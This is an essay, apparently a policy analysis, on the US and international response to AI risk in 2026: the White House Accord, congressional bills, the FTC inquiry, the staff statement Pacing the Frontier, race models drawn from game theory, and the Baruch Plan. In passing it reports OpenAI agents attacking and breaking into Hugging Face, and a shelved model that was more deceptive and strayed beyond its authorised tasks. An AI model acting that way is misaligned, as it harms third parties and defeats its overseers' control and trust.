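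The White House acted first. On 29 September Trump had lunch with the heads of the largest AI companies, and afterwards he and six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch but did not sign.

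The Accord calls for four layers of control at any company that trains and deploys frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and they should stop models from hacking or entering other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
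3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Unlike the June review, the Accord covers models that are still in training, and its language on hacking plainly reflects the summer's incidents. A company that followed all four steps would be less likely to repeat OpenAI's mistakes. But the auditors' findings go no further than a board committee, so nobody in this arrangement is as independent as an external authority would be.

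The Accord is a level 2 response because it creates no legal duty and sets no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding". Asked why the companies deserved to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." He also argued that the models are so complex that it is very hard for an outsider to examine them. METR and Redwood had just done much of that as outsiders, publishing 91 pages on the attack five weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility. However, they depended on OpenAI for the transcripts. A regulator with the power to demand documents would not need the company's consent.

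The people involved disagreed about how much the Accord had achieved. Amodei, who wants frontier development to slow down, told reporters that it was only "a start", and Zuckerberg said much the same. According to Basu, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the job as finished. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

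Self-regulation also has defenders outside the government. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the Accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Companies know their own systems best and can change a technical standard faster than Congress can amend a law. The difficulty is their incentives. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether companies heading for the largest stock market launches in history would restrain themselves when they could raise their share price instead. Anthropic warned investors in its draft prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

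Trump signed an executive order the same day. It told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Agencies must follow the order, but it places no duty on developers.

### The bill that one senator could stop

On the day of the lunch, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass a much stronger measure. His bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of frontier models would have to write safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

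Warner tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which passes a bill at once if no senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, which blocked the bill. The Senate never voted, so the episode doesn't show how many senators supported it. Senators often make such requests knowing that somebody will object, to force the opponent to object in public.

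Cruz said he shared the concern about safety and was working on his own bill about catastrophic risk with the Republican leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar. He thought Warner's bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against legislating in haste. His warning had some merit, since Warner's bill was so new that it did not yet have a number, but Cruz also chairs the committee that a slower bill would normally have to pass through.

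Warner said that he had not met a member of either party who thought Congress shouldn't act. If that is true, the obstacle was disagreement about who should hold the power and what should happen to state laws. This differs from the inattention that Barnett called implausible, but it also kept Congress from acting. Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Two of his other bills, one on health care cybersecurity and one on customer service at the tax agency, did pass the Senate.

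A few Republicans wanted more than the Accord. Hawley argued in The Washington Post that day for mandatory testing before release, on national security grounds. But the Republican House speaker, Mike Johnson, did not commit to any legislation when he spoke outside the White House. He said the technology had made the proposals of an earlier House task force obsolete. When reporters asked about Congress, he praised the companies' statement of principles.

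Johnson cited the companies' promises to explain why Congress could wait, while two of the company heads who had made those promises were calling them a beginning. This fits the pattern that Soares and Yudkowsky described, in which each side counts on the other to act. It is only one example, and Johnson might have opposed legislation anyway. Still, a voluntary accord gives a reluctant legislator a reason to give for waiting that he would otherwise lack.

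Schatz proposed that the Senate return to Washington if a "catastrophic event" involving AI happened before the election, and otherwise take up the subject afterwards. So he did not consider hundreds of agents breaking into another company serious enough to call senators back from the campaign.

### After the Accord

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its 120-day deadline falls at the start of February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. The task force belongs at level 1 until its powers are clear. Its leadership suggests that the government sees AI mainly as a national security matter.

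The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. The commission reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, in an investigation that had begun over the summer. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said it had made such demands of people at other AI companies, according to Axios.

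On the day of the Accord, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but not the FTC. Yet the FTC is using binding powers on developers, which is level 3, under existing law. Anthropic said that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. If Anthropic makes such changes, the case will reach level 4. However, the law covers unfair and deceptive practices, so it fits a company that misleads its customers better than one whose unreleased model attacks a third party.

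Courts may also step in. OpenAI faces a class action in San Francisco over the July attack, brought under California's law on computer access. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI can't avoid liability by saying the agents acted autonomously, and they cite the state's new law on frontier AI. A judgment against OpenAI would give every developer a financial reason to contain its agents, but it could take years.

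In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The two remarks can be reconciled, since Trump may have been using "guardrails" to mean something like the Accord, which companies set up themselves.

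In November Casar, who had supported a full ban, named a narrower ban on AI systems that build better AI systems as a priority for the next Congress. Sanders kept calling for the full ban and told the Senate in early December that AI was a "national emergency".

### Where each step falls

An unpassed bill counts as level 1, however strict its terms, because it shows that legislators are paying attention. This applies to the AI Kill Switch Act and the bills in the table.

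| Step | Date in 2026 | Level so far | Relation to the July attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI | May | 2 | Earlier |
| Executive Order 14409 and its review | June to August | 2 | Ordered earlier, finished after |
| FRONTIER Act | July | 1, would be 3 | Draft was earlier |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September | 1, would be 3 | Introduced after |
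| White House Accord | 29 September | 2 | After, partly a response |
| Warner's AI Safety Board bill | 29 September | 1, would be 3 | Brought to the Senate after |
| Super Intelligence Force | October | 1 | After |
| FTC demands | Summer to October | 3, no outcome yet | Partly about safety incidents |

The May agreements and the June order would exist even if the OpenAI agents had not attacked Hugging Face. The Accord is the measure the attack is most likely to have caused. Duball credits the hack with starting the latest push for safety, and the Accord's clause about hacking has no other obvious source. But by late September Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed intrusions too, and some developers were calling for a slower pace. Employees had made a similar appeal in the Pacing the Frontier statement. The attack probably gave the Accord its subject, and the incidents and appeals that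 followed kept that subject in the news.

The FTC investigation began "this summer", which could mean before or after 21 July. The commission's interest in privacy suggests that the attack was at most one of its reasons for investigating.

### A fast turn, or attention without constraint?

One reading of these months is that a reluctant government changed course quickly. Trump had revoked Biden's reporting rules and tried to override the states' rules. Fifteen days after he used the word "hoax", he got six of the most powerful people in the industry to promise independent audits, and within another week he assigned the problem to the head of the intelligence agencies. By November he was speaking of guardrails. Krueger would expect something like this, since he thinks leaders mostly need to notice the danger. Starting with a voluntary accord may also make it easier for the administration to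 pass a law later, and Roll Call reported that the Accord leaves room for one.

On the other reading, the government paid a great deal of attention to AI risk but left developers as free as before, since no federal measure that followed the attack has put a new legal duty on them. The same administration restricts chip exports and has designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, so it is willing to coerce AI companies but has chosen not to do so over catastrophic risk.

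The second reading better describes the position in early December 2026. The response compares poorly with that of 2023. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary promises to the White House before any model had attacked another firm or done anything similar, and a weak but binding order followed about three months later. In 2026, the companies made their promises after the attacks, and more than two months later there was still no binding rule.

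Two months are too few to refute the first reading, however, because it is a claim about direction. If the new Congress passed a version of the FRONTIER Act, or the Force recommended legal duties, that would be good evidence for a turn. A second accord with more signatures would not be, because companies can already make promises without the government's help.

The attack also had several features researchers wanted in a warning shot. It was sudden, AI was plainly to blame, and bills were ready or nearly ready. It killed nobody, and most people had never heard of Hugging Face, which may explain why the White House went only as far as level 2. A deadlier incident might have moved it further, but relying on that means hoping for a survivable disaster that is still serious enough to persuade Washington.

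## Pacing the Frontier: AI company staff ask the government to act

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. AI systems would then do much of the work of designing and training their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. The signatories saw a real risk that AI would improve too quickly for people to understand or control it.

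They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they want to be able to do so later. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

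The request doesn't define the tools, but some signatories described what they had in mind in personal comments. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wants developers to be more open about what they are training and how they use their models internally. Dawn Song of Meta wants measurements of risk that outsiders can verify, and thinks nobody can safely invent such a system during a crisis. Granting the request would take the government no further than level 1, because an effort to develop tools requires nothing of developers.

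### Who signed

The statement *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026). Of these, 867 gave their names and 267 signed anonymously. Anthropic staff contributed 533 signatures, OpenAI staff 330, Google staff 191 and Meta staff 62. Google employs many times more people than Anthropic, so concern among its staff was either much rarer or much harder to express. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026).

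The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the statement. *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (The Decoder) reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Nearly a quarter of the signatories still withheld their names, which is striking given that company leaders supported the statement.

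The brief wording let people with very different views sign. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation now, and Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worries that a badly designed slowdown would put control of AI in a few hands. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence that people inside the companies want the option of slowing down, but weak evidence that they support any particular way of doing it.

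### Is each side waiting for the other?

Soares and Yudkowsky claim that policymakers expect engineers to solve the problem, while engineers expect regulation to solve it, which would be diffusion of responsibility between institutions. The two are reporting what they have heard, so their claim can't show how common either belief is.

They also cite Sundar Pichai's remark that humanity will rally as the risk grows. Pichai made it in June 2025, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how likely AI was to destroy human civilisation. He called the risk "self-modulating" because he thought everyone would work to prevent the disaster if the risk were really high. He was talking about humanity as a whole, so the remark shows faith in a collective rescue but not that he was leaving the job to the government. His argument also relies on people judging the danger correctly and responding in time.

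The events of 2026 fit the claim in one respect. In July, employees asked the government to develop a way of slowing AI down. Five weeks later, Bores and colleagues, the sponsors of the state laws, asked the companies to agree on a way among themselves. But the legislators had already passed laws, and the employees were publicly asking for help. Unlike silently relying on others, which gives them no reason to act, asking for help at least corrects the mistaken belief that everything is under control.

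The companies' leaders have asked for rules too. On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause or slow frontier development, SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). Altman wants the government to have both the tools and the power to decide when to use them, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", a warning quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

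On 12 September Amodei published a three-step plan, summarised in Cheng's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (2026). First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to bring in authoritarian ones. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman said OpenAI would do the same and did not need to wait for legislation.

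Nolan reports that in the two months before the statement, the federal government had already restricted several new models, with few published rules. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. This was level 4, because an authority used its power to change what developers did. But the restrictions covered who could use finished models. They did not slow the training of new ones or prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

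### Restraint and lobbying

OpenAI has sometimes held back on its own. It paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face attack, and in late September it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety and one of the signatories in July, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

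Shelving a model shortly before its release costs money and gives competitors a chance to get ahead, so the decision is evidence of restraint. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, since customers don't want software that deceives them. Cancelling a release doesn't remove the danger inside the company, as the July attack showed. The pause in training was also short. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

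People in the industry have also fought regulation, as OpenAI did with California's SB 1047. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, acting in a personal capacity, helped launch Leading the Future. The political fund started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Anthropic, by contrast, endorsed SB 53 and in February 2026 gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates in favour of AI rules.

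The lobbying is evidence against Soares and Yudkowsky's claim, because people who are counting on a regulator don't pay to keep it away. It is also a reason to doubt that the companies' requests are sincere. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raises the question of what the companies have to gain from their warnings. A company risks little by calling for an international agreement that may never exist. Supporting a bill that would soon restrict it is better evidence that it wants rules, although SB 53 mostly required what Anthropic had already promised.

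Two simple games show why a company that resists rules binding mainly itself can still be sincere in asking for rules that bind everyone.

### A race that neither company can leave

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. They share earnings of 10. If both make the same choice, each gets 5. If only one races, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. Racing also creates danger for everyone, which lowers each company's result by 2 if one races and by 3 if both do. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning depends only on how the results rank. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

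| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 5, 5 | −1, 7 |
| A races | 7, −1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 7 by racing and 5 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and −1 by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 2, although each would get 5 if both slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI race as one.

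An outside authority has to change the payoffs, for example by fining a company that races. Better information doesn't help, because A still gains by racing when it knows for certain that B has slowed down. A fine of more than 2 makes slowing the better choice if the other company slows, and a fine of more than 3 makes it better whatever the other company does. If the authority catches only half of the offenders, the threshold of 3 rises to 6. Even the EU's maximum fine might be too small, since a company might gladly pay it for a lead over its rivals.

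The companies might cooperate without an authority if they expect to play many rounds. Suppose each slows down as long as the other does, but races in every later round if the other breaks the deal. Let *d* be the chance that each round is followed by another. Keeping the deal is worth 5/(1 − *d*) in total. Breaking it brings 7 once and 2 in each later round, which comes to 7 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping the deal is better if *d* is above 0.4.

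That condition may not hold for the danger the signatories were worried about. If the first company to automate AI research might gain a permanent lead, each round could be the last that matters, and the threat of future retaliation is no longer an effective deterrent.

### A race that both would leave if they were sure

Now suppose the companies can earn the same amounts as before, but the danger is greater. The danger lowers each company's payoff by 5 if one races and by 7 if both do.

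| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 5, 5 | −4, 4 |
| A races | 4, −4 | −2, −2 |

If B slows, A now does better by slowing too, because 5 is more than 4. If B races, A still does better by racing, because −2 is better than −4. In this kind of game, called an assurance game, each company wants to slow down if the other does, but not alone. If each expects the other to race, both race, and both expectations turn out to be correct.

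Each company's best choice depends on how confident it is that the other will slow down. If A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*, slowing is worth 5*p* − 4(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*). Slowing is better only if *p* is above two thirds. That confidence is harder to reach with more competitors. With five companies, even if each is 90 percent likely to slow down, the chance that all four of a company's rivals will do so is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. If a single racer does as much damage as before, that is just below the two-thirds threshold, so racing is still the better choice.

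In an assurance game, an authority may not need to punish anyone. It could inspect the companies and confirm to each that the others have slowed down. Resident evaluators like those Amodei proposed could do some of this if their findings reached the other companies. A government could also make an agreement legal, since competition law restricts deals between rivals. Stephanie Chan of Google mentions antitrust rules as an obstacle in her comment on the statement. A voluntary agreement with reliable inspection, which is only level 2, could therefore be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, slowing down usually requires enforced, binding rules.

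The two games differ only in how much the companies fear the danger. The dilemma becomes an assurance game once the damage from a single racer exceeds 4, the amount a company gains by pulling ahead. If a second racer also added more than 4 to the damage, each company would do best to slow down regardless of what the other did, and nobody would have to coordinate them.

Companies may also disagree about the danger. If company A is worried enough to hold back as long as B does (an assurance game), but B is less worried and would race whatever A did (a prisoner's dilemma), then B will race, and A, knowing this, will race too. Inspection and goodwill may therefore fail unless an authority can also restrain B.

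### Which game the companies are playing

The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is true in both games. To tell the games apart, one would have to know what a company would do if it were sure its rivals had slowed down.

Some signatories expect that it would slow down too. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the labs see that the others also want to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement helps establish common knowledge. Common knowledge is valuable when each party would slow down if it expected the others to (an assurance game), but nearly useless when each does better by continuing whatever the others do (a prisoner's dilemma).

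Amodei's essay supports the same view. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage and could greatly improve safety. In the game's terms, he thinks the danger outweighs the gain from pulling ahead. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to make the same argument, because it benefits when its rivals slow down.

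Companies' actions are better evidence. When Anthropic committed to resident evaluators, OpenAI followed within days, as one would expect in an assurance game. But evaluators cost far less than slower development. Anthropic was also preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and new investors may fear falling behind more than they fear a catastrophe. The company could therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma even if its employees are in an assurance game.

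The US government can inspect or punish American companies, but not Chinese ones. Dylan Moore of OpenAI signed the statement but thinks the United States should not slow down while its competitors keep advancing. Amodei thinks countries could most easily agree to ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. In his view, it would be harder to agree to test models before release, and hardest to agree on a "speed limit" for recursive self-improvement, which is what the signatories asked for help with. Ullas Gargi of Meta called the ozone treaty an inspiring model, though that treaty had the advantage that a substitute existed for the banned product. The White House Accord came two months after the statement and includes no way of slowing development.

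### What speaking up costs

Jacob Coxon signed the statement while working at Anthropic. Signing was fairly safe because Anthropic had endorsed it, but he took a bigger risk when he resigned publicly on 7 or 8 September. He had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had to reach superintelligence first.

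Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026). He presented this as proof that he had nothing to gain from talking up Anthropic's value. Giving up the shares makes his sincerity more credible, though he still owns shares in OpenAI, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners.

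*‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two colleagues still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, supported him publicly. Marks wrote that the more senior an employee was, the more concerned they were about extinction. Senator Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. Amodei published his plan a few days later. Coxon can't take all the credit, because the state legislators and Pachocki had issued their own warnings in the days before he resigned.

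Three OpenAI researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, lost their jobs. OpenAI first said, around 1 October, that it had parted ways with them for violating its procedures on sensitive information, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The three disputed this in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They had all signed the July statement, and Wang, commenting on it, had said that companies' incentives would otherwise lead to a race much faster than is ideal for safety.

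According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, one of the groups it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and according to the letter he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety above its short-term corporate interests.

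OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said an investigation had found that the researchers broke clear policies, but it did not say publicly what they had shared or with whom. Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a real confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. Outsiders can't tell what happened here without those details.

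The researchers feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety, a concern Dent (2026) also reports in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. That could happen even if the dismissals were justified. Colleagues who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't tell what is still safe to say, and the easiest response is to say less. In Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma, the more people lose by acting, the more likely it is that nobody acts.

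The dismissals also matter for the plan for resident evaluators, which Altman had welcomed less than three weeks before the dismissals were first reported. Evaluators learn much of what they know from staff, so they will learn less if staff are afraid to talk to them. An outside authority could reduce that fear by protecting those conversations in law. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company, but not staff who take their concerns to a private evaluator like METR.

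## The Baruch Plan: what states did without a world authority

The US government could force American AI companies to slow down together, but nobody can force both the United States and China to do so. In 1946 the United States proposed a world body with that kind of power over atomic energy. The proposal failed, and governments built weaker arrangements over the following decades. People debating an international authority for AI often cite this history, some as a model and some as a warning.

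### An authority that would own the atom

In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, Secretary of State James Byrnes asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to lead a committee on controlling atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the committee's consultants. They included Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb.

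The consultants rejected the obvious plan of banning atomic weapons and sending inspectors to check. HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced* quotes their view that there was "no prospect for security" in a ban that relied on "inspection and similar police-like methods". A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what a government intended to do with a plant it was allowed to run.

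The Acheson–Lilienthal report, finished in March, proposed to remove the guesswork by having an international Atomic Development Authority control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Countries could still use atomic energy for harmless purposes, such as medicine, but any government that enriched uranium by itself would be breaking the rules, whatever reason it gave. The authority would also spread its plants across many countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would know at once and would have plants of their own.

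The report did not say how to punish a country that broke the rules. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, the committee left this out to avoid suggesting that it mistrusted the Soviet Union.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch accepted most of it but insisted on "immediate and certain" punishment for violations, and he wanted to stop the five permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to escape it. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

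Acheson thought the clause on punishment was a mistake because only a war could stop a great power that broke the agreement, and countries could go to war without a clause that allowed it. Baruch argued that a rule is worth little if the strongest countries can excuse themselves from it. The problem was so hard because both arguments are sound.

Five days after Baruch's speech the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal. The two plans put the steps in opposite orders.

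| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | The authority takes control of uranium and plants everywhere | Every country bans atomic bombs and destroys any it has within three months |
| Last step | The United States gives up its bombs | Countries work out how to check compliance |
| Who takes the greater risk meanwhile | The Soviet Union, open to inspectors while only its rival has bombs | The United States, disarmed and unable to check on others |
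| Veto on punishment | Abolished | Kept |

Both governments might have preferred a world without atomic bombs and still refused to take the first risk, as in the assurance game between AI companies. The Soviet Union argued that the talks could not be fair while the United States had bombs to bargain with, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the website Atomic Archive. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll.

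The voting rules gave the Soviet Union another reason for suspicion, because the United States would usually have won in an authority that decided by majority vote. The commission had 12 members, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. At the end of December, ten of them voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

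A fairer offer might have failed too. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and many historians doubt that he would have accepted foreign inspectors on any terms. The Americans had less reason to compromise if they expected to stay ahead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to catch up, but with help from spies it took four.

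*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord draws a lesson from those spies. He expects that an AI project's key ideas would leak even if its security were as strict as that of the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, and that rivals would stay close behind. A leading project therefore could not count on having time to make its AI safe just before finishing it.

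### What governments built in its place

After the Soviet test in 1949, nearly eight more years passed before any international body had the job of inspecting atomic plants.

| Year | Arrangement | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Helps countries use atomic energy and checks that they don't divert material to bombs |
| 1963 | Hotline between Washington and Moscow | Let leaders exchange messages quickly in a crisis |
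| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Moved its members' nuclear tests underground |
| 1970 | Non-Proliferation Treaty takes effect | Lets five countries keep nuclear weapons for the time being, while other members renounce them |
| 1972 | First US–Soviet arms limits | Capped missiles and missile defences |
| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Abolished a class of missiles, with inspectors on site |
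| 1991 | START I | Cut the two countries' long-range weapons |
| 1996 | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Would ban all nuclear tests, but has never taken effect |

The IAEA is much weaker than the authority the consultants designed. It owns no uranium mines and can't close a plant. If its inspectors find a violation, its board can report the country to the Security Council, where the veto Baruch wanted to abolish still applies. Iraq ran a secret bomb programme for years while the agency inspected its declared sites. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a bomb three years later and has kept its weapons despite sanctions.

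Still, far fewer countries have the bomb than people once feared. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have it by the 1970s, and in 2026 the number is nine. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. The treaties are only part of the reason. The United States promised to defend its allies, which gave countries such as Japan and West Germany less reason to build bombs, and the largest cuts in warheads came as the Cold War ended.

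Bilateral limits also lasted only as long as both sides wanted them. GovInfo's *The Baruch Plan*, a study Congress published in 1972, welcomed that year's agreements in its introduction as setting limits "at least for a time". The United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002 and the one on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

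Deterrence also did much to prevent nuclear war. Each side knew that attacking would bring its own destruction, which was a strong reason not to start a war on purpose but a weak safeguard against mistakes. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Another officer might have reported an attack.

The absence of nuclear war can't show how safe these arrangements were. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent a year, the world would still have had a 45 percent chance (0.99⁸⁰) of avoiding one for 80 years. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one would have been 92 percent. Eighty years without nuclear war therefore favour the lower estimate by only about two to one. Deterrence offers even less protection from loss of control over AI, because threatening a government can't prevent an accident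 it doesn't foresee.

### No power above the states

A court can compel a company because the state behind the court has police and can seize property, but nobody has that power over a state. Near the end of the Second World War, some planners wanted to create it by giving the new world organisation its own air force. According to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), American international lawyers discussed in 1944 whether such a force could be "an effective spearpoint for police action". Enthusiasm for the idea had waned within months, by the time diplomats met at Dumbarton Oaks to plan the United Nations.

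An international authority therefore exists only as far as states create it and keep obeying it. It can still be strong. European Union members have set up a court that can fine them, and the Montreal Protocol's trade rules made it expensive for countries to stay out. But Britain was free to leave the EU, and any government can decide to disobey and accept the consequences.

Anyone who expects "the world" to step in on AI is relying mainly on the United States and China, where the leading developers are based. No institution could overrule them if they both refused to act.

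### What exists for AI in late 2026

Governments have held three more summits since Bletchley. The Seoul summit in May 2024 was level 2. There, 16 companies, including one from China, promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its most serious risks within limits they would set themselves. The next two summits were level 1. At Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign even a non-binding declaration, and the summit in India a year later was mostly about spreading AI's benefits.

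The United Nations has moved away from the idea of an AI agency. In 2023 its secretary-general, António Guterres, supported a body like the IAEA, as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) notes. But the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, did not mention one. *Silicon Sovereigns* concluded that there was "no appetite for anything remotely as elaborate" as the IAEA. Members set up a scientific panel and a regular Global Dialogue instead.

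The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel also warned that clear evidence may come too late for policymakers to act on it. Days later, governments, companies, academics and campaigners met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue, which lasted two days (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026). Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can require developers to do anything, so both are at level 1.

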